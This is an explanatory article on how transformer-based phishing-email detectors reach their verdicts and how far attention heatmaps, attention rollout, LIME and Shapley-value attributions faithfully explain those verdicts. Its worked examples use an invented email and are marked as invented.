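# Explaining why transformer models flag emails as phishing

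## How a transformer flags an email, and what an explanation must do

Phishing is a type of fraud in which an attacker poses as a bank, an employer or a help desk, usually by email, to get the recipient to give up a password, money or other information. Early filters used fixed rules and blocklists. Researchers have since trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to tell phishing from legitimate mail by its wording. These detectors do well on standard test collections. *An Explainable Transformer-based Model for Phishing Email Detection* (Uddin and Sarker, 2024) reported 97.5 per cent accuracy on emails held back from training, and *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (Sajad U P, 2025) reported 98.1 per cent, apparently on the same public collection of about 18,650 emails.

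Such a detector outputs a number without a reason. An explanation of a phishing flag is an account of what in the email produced that number. It can be highlighted words, a list of word scores or a written sentence. Software can produce all of these in seconds, but checking whether they are true is much harder.

### From words to a verdict

Take a short email, invented for illustration:

> Your mailbox is full. Verify your account today. IT Help Desk

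The detector that receives it is typically a version of BERT, a language model from Google. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the model on books and Wikipedia by hiding 15 per cent of the text and having it predict the missing pieces from the words on both sides. A developer then fine-tunes the model to detect phishing by adding a small output layer, feeding in emails labelled phishing or legitimate, and adjusting all the model's weights until its outputs match the labels. Both phishing studies above used DistilBERT, a compressed BERT with about 66 million weights instead of 110 million.

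The first step is to split the email into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words usually stay whole, while rare ones are split. In one of Uddin and Sarker's test emails, "neonate" became "neon" and "ate". Sajad U P also converts all text to lower case, so the "IT" in "IT Help Desk" becomes the same token as the pronoun "it", and the model can distinguish them only by the neighbouring words. Uddin and Sarker kept at most 512 tokens per email and Sajad U P kept at most 256, so any text past the limit cannot affect the score.

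The model then turns each token into a list of numbers (768 in the smaller BERT) that encodes the token and its position. In every attention layer, several attention heads working in parallel update each token's list with information from the other tokens' lists. By the last layer, the list that began as "account" also reflects "verify", "today" and the other tokens. An attention weight is the share of information that one token's list receives from another's in one head of one layer. DistilBERT has six layers of twelve heads each. If every word of the invented email is a single token, the email has 15 tokens, including punctuation and the markers at either end, and DistilBERT computes 16,200 attention weights for it. Researchers dispute whether these weights explain anything about the verdict.

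A BERT-style classifier decides from the final state of the [CLS] token, one of the two markers. This token stands at the start of the text and represents no word, but it takes in information from the other tokens in every layer. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) points out that its final state has to contain everything the classifier needs from the whole email. Devlin and colleagues note that this state is not a meaningful summary before fine-tuning, so what it holds in a phishing detector depends heavily on the labelled emails the developer used.

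The output layer converts the [CLS] state into two raw scores, *a* for phishing and *b* for legitimate. A formula called softmax turns them into a probability:

p(phishing) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

The result depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a gap of about 2.94 gives 0.95. Finally, the detector compares this phishing score with a threshold, often 0.5, and flags the email if the score reaches it. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms (legitimate emails that are flagged) but more missed phishing emails. A score of 0.95 does not guarantee that 95 of every 100 emails with that score are phishing; someone has to check this against real mail.

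Suppose the detector gives the invented email a score of 0.95, and an engineer deletes parts of the email and records the new scores. All these scores are invented too. The engineer always keeps "Your mailbox is full" but can remove the units V ("verify your account"), T ("today") and H ("IT Help Desk").

| Units present | Phishing score | Verdict at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | passes |
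| T | 0.20 | passes |
| H | 0.30 | passes |
| T and H | 0.40 | passes |
| V | 0.60 | flagged |
| V and H | 0.70 | flagged |
| V and T | 0.80 | flagged |
| V, T and H | 0.95 | flagged |

The detector flags every version that contains V and no version that lacks it. At this threshold, the verdict depends only on "verify your account", although all three units affect the score. If the threshold were 0.65, V would no longer be enough without one of the other units. So the reason the detector flags an email can differ from the reason its score is high.

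Even V's contribution depends on what else is in the email. It adds 0.50 to the bare first sentence, 0.40 when the signature is there, 0.60 when "today" is there, and 0.55 when both are. Methods that assign one score to each word differ largely in how they handle this variation.

### Asking a language model instead

A second kind of detector uses a large language model of the sort behind chatbots, which need not be fine-tuned on phishing mail. A developer gives it the email with an instruction to return a verdict. In *ChatSpamDetector* (2024), GPT-4 returned a yes-or-no flag, a score out of 10 and written reasons. It scored one test email that claimed to come from Microsoft's account team 8, citing a sender domain unrelated to Microsoft. *APOLLO* (2024) also prompts the model for a label, a probability and three to five explained features, then uses a second prompt to turn them into a warning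 for the recipient.

The two kinds of detector fail differently, and they also differ in speed and cost. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), on a test set where one email in ten was phishing, GPT-4o with a plain prompt caught every phishing email, but 24 per cent of its flags were false alarms. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do better. A BERT-style classifier processes the email in one pass, while a language model writes its answer token by token. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, estimates that the classifier takes 10 to 70 milliseconds and the language model half a second to five seconds, with each decision costing 40 to 400 times more on the language model. These are a practitioner's rough estimates, and they vary with hardware and email length. Some researchers take a middle approach and fine-tune language models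 on phishing emails. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes doing this with Llama, Gemma and Mistral models of 8 to 12 billion weights.

The classifier outputs only a number, so a separate method has to supply the reasons afterwards. The language model generates its reasons as text along with its verdict, and they need checking like any other explanation, even though they look like an account of how the model reached that verdict. *PiMRef* (2025) traces mistakes in ChatSpamDetector to cases where the model had to judge impersonation without knowing the real sender's address. For example, GPT could accept a made-up domain as a conference's own because the name looked right.

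### What the text leaves out

*MeAJOR Corpus* (2025) lists six places where researchers look for signs of phishing: the links, the attachments, the headers, the HTML structure, the external reputation of the domains, and the body text, which is the only one a text-only detector receives.

Headers are the technical lines at the top of an email, mostly hidden from the reader. According to *SOK* (2019), they record the sender, the route through the mail servers and the results of checks against forged addresses. Passing these checks doesn't prove that an email is genuine. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) notes that they often break or are misconfigured, and the fake Microsoft email above had passed them. The same paper describes filters that score a sender by how much spam and good mail came from that address before. Links can also hide information, because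 the address on the screen can differ from the page that opens. Comparing the two is the standard form of link analysis in *Towards Text-based Phishing Detection* (2021).

In *AURA*, Berjawi, Fahs and Khatoun (2026) measured how much accuracy a detector loses by reading only an email's text. They trained a DistilBERT model to detect spam and phishing, then tested it with and without a second model that examines links. They compared F1 scores, which combine false alarms and misses and reach 1 for a perfect detector. Text alone scored 0.950, links alone 0.549, and the full system 0.986, so most of the usable signal was in the wording, at least in the collections they used.

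But wording alone can't always show whether an email is phishing. A company's real help desk might send exactly the three lines of the invented email, and an attacker might copy them. The two messages would differ in their headers and in where any link leads, but a text-only detector would have to give them the same score. The recipient couldn't tell from any explanation of that score which message had arrived.

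### Who wants the reason

*Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) advises anyone building an explanation to establish first whether it concerns one decision or the whole model, how much time the user has, what the user already knows, and which part of the problem needs explaining. The answers to these questions vary a lot for phishing flags.

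The engineer who maintains the detector has time and expertise, and usually needs an explanation for debugging. The engineer may want to find out why the model flags the payroll newsletter every month, or whether it has picked up a corpus artefact, which is a feature that separates the classes in the training collection but has nothing to do with phishing. The explanation must give the model's actual reason, even if that reason is embarrassing.

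An analyst reviewing flagged and reported mail has minutes to decide whether each flag is right. When phishing is rare, a larger share of flags are false than the accuracy figures suggest. Uddin and Sarker's detector was 97.5 per cent accurate in testing, flagging 116 of 3,351 legitimate emails and missing 24 of 2,240 phishing emails. At those rates, 10,000 emails of which 100 are phishing would produce about 99 correct flags and 343 false alarms. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites one large operation where only about 0.01 per cent of daily security alerts of all kinds led back to a true attack. It describes analysts who cope by skimming, suppressing whole categories of alert and relying on the tool's own severity score. An explanation could help analysts sort flagged mail faster, but it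 could also give a tired analyst another reason to agree with the tool.

The recipient usually has no training and only seconds to decide whether to click. A list of word scores is little use to them. An explanation such as "This asks for your password, and the sender is not your IT department" would help, if the system can identify the sender.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what determined the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. A follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), stresses that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right. The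 analyst and the recipient also need a third test, usefulness, which is whether people make better decisions with the explanation than without it.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator that has learned from explanations written by people. Its output resembles those explanations, but nothing ties it to the model's computation. Suppose such a generator justified the flag on the invented email with "the link leads to a fake login page". Most readers would find this plausible. But if the detector works from text alone, this cannot be why it flagged the email, even if the link does lead to a fake login page, because the link's destination was never part of its input.

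An explanation can also be faithful but give a poor reason for flagging an email. *PiMRef* examines D-Fence, an earlier phishing detector, and finds that it relies heavily on the number of "Received" headers, the lines that mail servers add as they pass a message along. "Flagged because it went through too few servers" would then be a faithful explanation, but legitimate emails take many different routes, and an attacker can add fake lines. An engineer could use this explanation but the recipient could not, so usefulness has to be judged for a particular person and task.

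An explanation can be useful without being faithful, as a hypothetical case from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. A system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users find the words more convincing than the punctuation, so they accept more of the correct outputs and fewer of the wrong ones. Their decisions improve, even though the highlights have no connection with what the model used. Better decisions in a trial with people therefore can't establish that an explanation is faithful.

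Expert approval cannot show that an explanation is faithful to the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. This is a fair objection to much of the phishing literature. Uddin and Sarker present highlighted words as the answer to "why" the model chose its verdict, but their two highlighting tools disagreed on the same email. One showed the word "a" pushing the verdict towards phishing, and the other showed it pushing away. Uddin and Sarker attribute the differences to the tools' different procedures, which is probably correct but does not establish which tool, if either, matched the model.

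Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so loses something. They propose judging faithfulness by degree instead. The invented email illustrates how two explanations might differ in this way. "Flagged because it claims to come from the IT help desk" has some basis, since deleting the signature lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.80. "Flagged because it asks you to verify your account" is much more faithful, because deleting that phrase lowers the score to 0.40 and removes the flag.

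The comparison takes only eight scores when an email has three removable units, but a 200-word email has about 10^60 possible versions with words deleted, too many to score. Deletion also shows only how the score changes, not how the network computed it. Researchers instead use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree from one model or task to the next. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

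## What attention weights show about a flagged email

A transformer computes attention weights whenever it reads an email, so a developer can turn them into an explanation with almost no extra computation. The explanation is usually a heatmap that shades words darker the more attention they receive. Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, timed several methods on short social media posts. Averaged attention took about 0.00004 seconds per post, while LIME, which deletes random words and scores the text again, took 38 seconds. But a heatmap shows where the model moved information, which may not be why it flagged the email.

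### How the model computes a weight

Each attention head multiplies every token's list of numbers by three matrices learned in training. This gives the token three shorter lists, known as its query, key and value, which have 64 numbers each in DistilBERT. Queries and keys determine how much information passes between two tokens, and the value is the information that passes. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, give the standard formula:

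Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of a key. To update the [CLS] token, the head computes a match score for each token by multiplying the [CLS] query by that token's key, number by number, and adding up the products. It divides each score by √d, here √64 or 8, and softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. For three tokens with results of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then adds the three tokens' values together in those proportions.

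One head's weights form a square table called an attention matrix, with a row for each token that receives information. The invented email produces 225 weights per head. These weights don't describe the later steps in each layer. After the heads have run, the layer combines their outputs and adds the result to each token's existing list, a step called a residual connection. A small feed-forward network then processes each token's list separately, with its own residual connection.

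Attention heads also track patterns that have little to do with the verdict. In earlier studies that Eggen and colleagues summarise, early layers focused mostly on word positions, middle layers matched grammatical relations most closely, and some individual heads followed one particular relation. A large weight between "verify" and "account" might therefore only reflect that "account" is the object of "verify".

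### The choices behind a heatmap

The [CLS] rows of DistilBERT's 72 matrices, one for each head, contain 1,080 weights for the invented email. A heatmap shows one number per word, so the developer must combine or discard most of them. Mylonas and colleagues counted the ways to do this. A developer can average the heads, multiply them or pick one, and has the same options for the layers. The developer can then get one number per token from the final matrix in four ways, such as reading its [CLS] row or averaging each column. This makes 448 possible heatmaps for DistilBERT and 784 for the smaller version of BERT. The most common choice in the literature is to average across heads and layers and read the [CLS] row.

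No single way of combining attention layers and heads worked best for every text. When Mylonas and colleagues looked for the heatmap that best matched the words human annotators had marked, averaging the layers was the best option in only 36 per cent of cases, and averaging the heads in 27 per cent.

Suppose a developer averages the attention weights from the last layer's twelve heads for the invented email and reads the [CLS] row. The table compares these weights, also invented, with the effect of deleting each unit.

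| Part of the email | Attention from [CLS] | Share without special tokens | Fall in score when deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special tokens | 0.50 | not shown | not tested |
| H ("IT Help Desk") | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| V ("verify your account") | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| T ("today") | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Everything else | 0.10 | 0.20 | not tested |

Half of the attention goes to the two markers. If the developer leaves them out and rescales the remaining weights, the signature becomes the darkest part of the heatmap. An analyst would probably conclude that the detector flagged the email for posing as the IT department. But deleting the signature lowers the score less than deleting either of the other units, and the email stays flagged without it.

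The heatmap changes again if the developer shades single words. The signature's 0.22 is spread over three tokens, or about 0.07 each, so "today" becomes the darkest word at 0.08. Averaging the heads also hides differences between them. The heatmap would look the same whether "verify your account" had a weight of 0.10 in every head, or 0.65 in one head and 0.05 in the other eleven.

### Tracing attention back to the words

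Each layer mixes information between tokens, so a large weight on "desk" in the last layer is a weight on information from other words as well as "desk". Abnar and Zuidema (*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, 2020) proposed attention rollout to trace the information back through the layers to the original words.

Rollout first averages the heads in each layer. It then allows for the residual connection by averaging the resulting matrix with the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) writes this as:

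Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

Finally, rollout multiplies the adjusted matrices together, with the last layer on the left. Take a model with two layers and two tokens, the first of which is [CLS]:

| | Original matrix | After averaging with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | [[0.6, 0.4], [0.2, 0.8]] | [[0.8, 0.2], [0.1, 0.9]] |
| Layer 2 | [[0.5, 0.5], [0.3, 0.7]] | [[0.75, 0.25], [0.15, 0.85]] |

The first row of the product shows where the final [CLS] state came from:

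- share from [CLS] itself: 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.625
- share from the other token: 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.375

The other token's share consists of 0.15 that reached [CLS] through layer 1 and stayed there, and 0.225 that reached it through layer 2.

Multiplying the original matrices without the identity would give 0.4 and 0.6, which reverses the order. So the result depends heavily on the assumption that the residual connection supplies exactly half of every token's new state. Rollout doesn't test this assumption. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not an exact account of how the model's internal states change.

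*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* points out another limitation of rollout: it estimates each token's contribution to [CLS] regardless of which class scores highest. For a phishing detector, the heatmap for "why phishing" would therefore be identical to the one for "why legitimate".

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from each word to [CLS]. It is much slower than rollout on long emails, because doubling the length multiplies rollout's computation by about four and attention flow's by about sixteen.

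The evidence on whether rollout improves on raw attention is mixed. The survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) reports that both rollout and attention flow agree more closely than raw weights with gradient-based importance scores, which measure how sensitive the output is to each token. But Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, found that rollout did worse than raw attention on most of their measures. Removing the tokens that rollout ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.073 on average, compared with 0.136 for raw attention and 0.028 for a random ranking. The models tested answer questions about images, so the numbers may differ for email, but they don't support preferring rollout by default.

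### Why a weight is not a contribution

A weight is the proportion of a value list that a head passes on, but it doesn't show what the list contains. Suppose the values of the signature would raise the phishing raw score by 0.5 if they made up the whole mixture, while those of "verify your account" would raise it by 4. With the weights above, the signature adds 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.11, and "verify your account" adds 0.10 × 4 = 0.40 despite its smaller weight. The special tokens could take half of the attention and add nothing if their values had no effect on the score.

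A word can also lower the phishing score, but softmax makes every attention weight positive, so the heatmap can shade that word as darkly as one that raises the score. If the values of "Your mailbox is full" and the punctuation would lower the raw score by 1 before weighting, their weight of 0.10 would make their contribution −0.10, but the heatmap would still shade them as though they supported the flag.

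Attention weights also leave out the residual connection, which carries the earlier state of [CLS] past the attention step. The weights do not show how large that state is compared with what the heads add, so a layer could have very uneven attention weights and still change [CLS] very little. Even comparing the two would be a simplification, because the feed-forward network and the output layer then process the result.

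### "Attention is not explanation"

The dispute over attention began with simpler models than BERT. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) worked mainly with LSTMs, recurrent networks that read text one word at a time, and added a single attention layer on top. They compared each word's attention weight with its gradient and with the change in output when they left the word out. The attention weights often agreed only weakly with the other two measures.

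They then kept each trained model fixed and searched for very different attention weights that would produce almost the same output, and they often found them. If a detector gives an email the same score whether its attention is on "verify" or on "mailbox", it is hard to call either heatmap the reason for the score.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the ranking of attention weights by setting them to zero, largest first, until the classifier changed its decision. If the largest weights marked the deciding words, a few removals should have been enough, but it often took many more. Removing weights in order of their gradients, or of their gradients multiplied by attention, usually changed the decision sooner. Most of the models used a recurrent encoder (the part of the network that processes the words before the attention layer), although some used other kinds.

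Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a model learns its attention weights together with its other weights, so changing the attention weights afterwards creates a model that training would never have produced. They also argued that a decision can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second set of attention weights does not rule out the first.

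"Attention is not not Explanation" also used LSTMs. Its first experiment set all attention weights equal and retrained the models. On some datasets this hardly reduced accuracy, so those tasks could not show much about attention either way. Another experiment trained complete models to give the original outputs with different attention weights. This was possible, but the new weights were less useful than the original ones when each set was transferred to a simpler network that processed each word separately. The original weights had therefore captured something real about which words mattered.

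Bastings and Filippova (2020) argued in *The Elephant in the Interpretability Room* that finding out which input words led to a prediction calls for methods designed for that purpose, such as gradients or deletion, because these take the whole computation into account. They thought attention could still be worth studying as part of how a model works. This distinction seems right for phishing detectors, since an analyst asking about a flagged email wants to know which words led to the flag.

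The measurements from the early experiments don't transfer directly to BERT. In an LSTM classifier with one attention layer, the weighted sum goes straight to the output layer, whereas DistilBERT has 72 attention heads and residual connections between layers. But the causes of the problem are present in both kinds of model. They mix information between words before the last attention step, and they can give the same output with different attention weights. Mylonas and colleagues describe a result showing that a transformer's attention weights are not uniquely determined when a text has more tokens than a head's vectors have dimensions. In DistilBERT those vectors have 64 dimensions, and many ordinary emails have more than 64 tokens.

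Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, compared five kinds of encoder. Removing the single word with the most attention changed the decision in 4.8 per cent of cases with BERT, 6.2 per cent with an LSTM and 9.3 per cent with a convolutional network. A low rate doesn't prove that the attention ranking is wrong, because some texts have no single deciding word. But when they removed tokens from BERT's input in order of attention, they had to remove 59 per cent on average to change the decision. When they ranked words by the effect of deleting each one, the average across their BERT results was about 44 per cent. They had added a separate attention layer on top of BERT, so the attention figures for BERT do not describe its own attention heads.

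### Checking the direction of a highlighted word

Liu and colleagues focused on whether an explanation gets the direction of a word's effect right. Their faithfulness violation test takes the token with the largest explanation weight, ignoring its sign, and removes or masks it. It then calculates:

ΔC = confidence in the original verdict − confidence without the token

An explanation fails if the weight of its highest-weighted token has the opposite sign to ΔC, the drop in the model's confidence when that token is removed. Attention weights are always positive, so a heatmap fails when removing that token makes the model more confident in its verdict.

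If we treat the three units of the invented email as tokens, the signature is the darkest in the heatmap. Its ΔC is 0.15, so the heatmap passes the test, even though the signature has the smallest effect of the three. The test checks only the direction of the top-ranked token's effect, not its size.

Raw attention did badly even by this limited standard. The table shows the share of failures in the transformer experiments and the average fall in confidence after Liu and colleagues removed each method's highest-ranked tokens.

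| Method | Failures (lower is better) | Fall in confidence (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 46.8% | 0.028 |
| Raw attention | 45.4% | 0.136 |
| Attention rollout | 43.4% | 0.073 |
| Attention scaled by the size of the values | 42.3% | 0.146 |
| Attention combined with gradients in all layers | 21.2% | 0.318 |

Raw attention was much better than chance at finding tokens that affected the verdict, but hardly better than chance at finding tokens that supported it. Taking the size of the value vectors into account helped only slightly, because size doesn't show whether a token supports or opposes the verdict. A heatmap of a flagged email could therefore highlight words that made the detector less likely to flag it, without distinguishing them from words that made it more likely to.

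The transformers in this experiment answered questions about images. For ordinary text classification, Liu and colleagues used LSTMs and convolutional networks. Raw attention failed 30.9 per cent of the time across all their non-transformer models, and failures became more common as they added layers to the text models. These results suggest that the problem is likely to affect a transformer that flags phishing emails, but they do not give a failure rate for one.

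### Adding gradients to attention

The most successful repair multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, which measures how much the phishing score would change if that weight increased slightly. The sign of the result shows whether increasing the weight would raise or lower the score, and weights that hardly affect the score count for less. On Yelp reviews, Liu and colleagues found that this method reduced failures from 31 per cent to 2 per cent. Using only the sign of the gradient reduced them to 16 per cent, so the size of the gradient also matters.

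Skipping the softmax step is a simpler way to get negative numbers. Mylonas and colleagues tried this with averaged attention, and it came last in their faithfulness comparison on BERT. Many of the resulting explanations contained only negative numbers.

Eggen and colleagues combined attention with both gradients and Shapley values, which share out a result among the parts that produced it. They multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, set negative gradients to zero, and averaged over all heads and layers. Their best version used only the [CLS] row. Because the parts simply add up in that version, the Shapley calculation only rescales the gradient-weighted attention, as they acknowledge, so any improvement comes from the gradients.

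The methods were tested on BERT models fine-tuned for film reviews and news topics. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score after removing the most important words, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall after keeping only those words, so lower is better.

| Method | Short film reviews (SST-2) | Long film reviews (IMDb) | News topics (AG News) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Comprehensiveness** | | | |
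| Random ranking | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention from [CLS] | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| [CLS] attention with gradients | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |
| **Sufficiency** | | | |
| Random ranking | 0.279 | 0.302 | 0.296 |
| Attention from [CLS] | 0.221 | 0.237 | 0.208 |
| [CLS] attention with gradients | 0.153 | 0.208 | 0.170 |
| SHAP | 0.149 | 0.179 | 0.160 |

SHAP estimates Shapley values by running the model many times on altered text. The gradient-weighted attention method matched SHAP within the margin of error on short reviews, but results were split on long reviews, and SHAP did better on news. The attention method needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model, which would be an advantage for a busy mail filter. But it discards negative gradients, so it cannot show which words counted against a phishing verdict.

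Plain attention beat the random ranking throughout, so it has some value on BERT. Mylonas and colleagues reached a similar result with a different faithfulness measure. Among ten methods tested on BERT, averaged attention had a mean rank of 7.7, close to LIME at 7.9 and behind integrated gradients, another gradient method, at 6.7. They also built a tool that tries the possible heatmaps for each text and keeps the most faithful one. This improved the mean rank to 2.4, but they scored the tool with the same measure it used to choose heatmaps. In a separate comparison with words marked by people, the tool had a mean rank of 3.6 and averaged attention had 7.2. The search took 132 seconds per long film review, so the tool lacks the speed that makes attention attractive.

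Chrysostomou and Aletras instead changed the model by adding a learned score for each word in the vocabulary, independent of context, and using it to scale the attention. With gradient-weighted attention on BERT, the share of tokens they had to remove to change a decision fell from 52 to 29 per cent. Accuracy stayed about the same in most cases, although BERT's fell by a point or two on some datasets. An engineer would have to retrain the detector to use this method, so it cannot explain flags from a detector already in service.

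### What phishing studies have done with attention

Gary Monaghan's thesis at the National College of Ireland, *Explainable Large Language Model (LLM)-Based Detection of Advanced Social Engineering Tactics*, shows how easily an attention heatmap can seem to confirm a theory about a detector. Monaghan trained DistilBERT, RoBERTa (a BERT variant with more extensive pre-training) and a small GPT-style model on emails written by GPT-4o. He then plotted attention for a message that threatened to cut off an employee's access within two hours over a compliance violation. His method chapter lists attention rollout, but he plotted attention from the final layer.

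Monaghan reported that one RoBERTa model placed 83 per cent of its attention on what he called three tokens: "violation", "2 hours" and "violation" again, although the email contains "violation" only once. A DistilBERT model placed 64 per cent on punctuation. He concluded that RoBERTa had focused on manipulative language, and that DistilBERT's attention to shortcuts predicted its failure on real phishing emails.

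A single email can't support that conclusion, and his accuracy figures weaken it further. He reports an F1 score on outside emails of 0.559 for the RoBERTa model, but gives both 0.085 and 0.644 for the DistilBERT model. The model with the more convincing heatmap classified only 58 per cent of the outside emails correctly, and whether it was the better detector depends on which DistilBERT score is correct.

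The attention to punctuation could have other explanations too. By the final layer, the list of numbers for a full stop can contain information from the whole sentence before it, or its value may add very little to [CLS]. In a 2026 study of a DistilBERT phishing detector, rollout also highlighted special tokens and ordinary words, which is just as hard to interpret from a heatmap alone.

Monaghan does not report testing whether either heatmap was faithful. He could have removed "violation" from the email and run RoBERTa again, then removed the punctuation and run DistilBERT again. This would have taken little extra work, since he had the models and had already written code to alter emails for his robustness tests.

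## Scoring each word's contribution with LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients

Deleting each word in turn and rerunning the detector produces a simple attribution, a set of numbers that measure how much each word pushed the score towards phishing or legitimate. Unlike attention weights, these numbers can be negative.

For the invented email, the numbers are 0.55 for "verify your account" (V), 0.25 for "today" (T) and 0.15 for the signature (H). A 200-word email would need 201 runs of the detector. This method handles repetition poorly. If an email asks the reader twice to verify an account, deleting either request may hardly change the score, so both will look unimportant.

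LIME and SHAP deal with repetition by removing several words at once. Greco et al. describe both as model-agnostic, meaning an engineer can apply them to an existing detector without knowing how it works inside. Integrated gradients needs access to the model's weights. Sajad U P applied all three to the same DistilBERT phishing detector.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). It has four steps:

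1. Make thousands of copies of the email, each with a random set of words deleted.
2. Run the detector on every copy and record the scores.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more of the original email it keeps.
4. Find the weighted sum of words that best predicts the scores, counting errors on heavily weighted copies most.

In symbols, LIME picks the numbers w₀, w₁, ..., wₙ that minimise

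Σ π(z) [f(z) − (w₀ + w₁z₁ + ... + wₙzₙ)]²

Here z is a copy of the email, f(z) is its phishing score, and zᵢ is 1 if the copy contains word i and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient wᵢ is the attribution of word i. The weight π(z) comes from a formula called the kernel, which in the standard LIME software for text is exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is 1 minus the square root of the share of words kept, and σ is the kernel width, 0.25 by default. A copy that keeps half the words gets a weight of 0.50, and one that keeps a tenth gets 0.02.

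The invented email has only eight versions, so LIME can use each of them once. With the default kernel, the full email has a weight of 1. Versions missing one unit have a weight of 0.76, versions missing two have 0.24, and the bare first sentence has almost none. The best fit, leaving aside a small penalty that the software puts on large numbers, is:

score ≈ 0.056 + 0.527 V + 0.203 T + 0.151 H

This sum predicts 0.938 for the full email, where the true score is 0.95, and 0.056 for the first sentence alone, where the true score is 0.10. LIME assumes that such a sum describes the detector well enough near the email, and an engineer can check this by comparing predicted and true scores.

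The scores depend on the kernel width, a setting that has nothing to do with the detector. As the kernel narrows, only the full email and the versions missing one unit count, and the scores approach the single-deletion figures of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.15. With a very wide kernel, all eight versions count equally, and the fit gives 0.5125 for V and 0.1625 for both T and H. So "today" can score clearly higher than the signature or exactly the same.

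The scores also depend on how many altered copies of the email LIME makes. The default is 5,000, a tiny fraction of the possible versions of a 200-word email, and each run draws a different random set. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many. If two runs on the same email rank the top words differently, there were too few copies.

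These copies make LIME slow. At Roitman's estimated speed for a classifier, 5,000 consecutive runs would take between 50 seconds and six minutes, though a graphics processor can handle many copies at once. An analyst could wait for LIME to explain a disputed email, but a mail filter could hardly run it on every message. *Explain, Don't Just Warn!* (2025), which is about phishing websites, says that both LIME and SHAP are computationally intensive and that their explanations are often too technical for ordinary users.

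### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017) based SHAP on them in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. To calculate them for an email, we start with the blank version, add the words back one at a time in some order, and record how much each word raises or lowers the score. A word's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders.

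The invented email has three units and so six orders. Here the "blank" version is the first sentence alone, which scores 0.10.

| Order of adding | V adds | T adds | H adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, T, H | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| V, H, T | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| T, V, H | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| T, H, V | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| H, V, T | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| H, T, V | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| **Average** | **0.517** | **0.167** | **0.167** |

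The three averages add up to 0.85, which is the full email's score of 0.95 minus the starting score of 0.10. Shapley values always add up in this way, a property called completeness. The general formula gives the same result without listing every order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other units, |S| is the number of units in S, and n is the total number of units. For V, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for T alone, 1/6 for H alone, and 1/3 for T and H together. That gives 0.50/3 + 0.60/6 + 0.40/6 + 0.55/3 = 0.517.

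"Today" and the signature have equal Shapley values here, although deleting "today" from the full email lowers the score by 0.25 and deleting the signature lowers it by only 0.15. "Today" adds most when the email contains the request to verify an account, while the signature adds most when that request is missing. The Shapley calculation averages over both situations, so the differences cancel.

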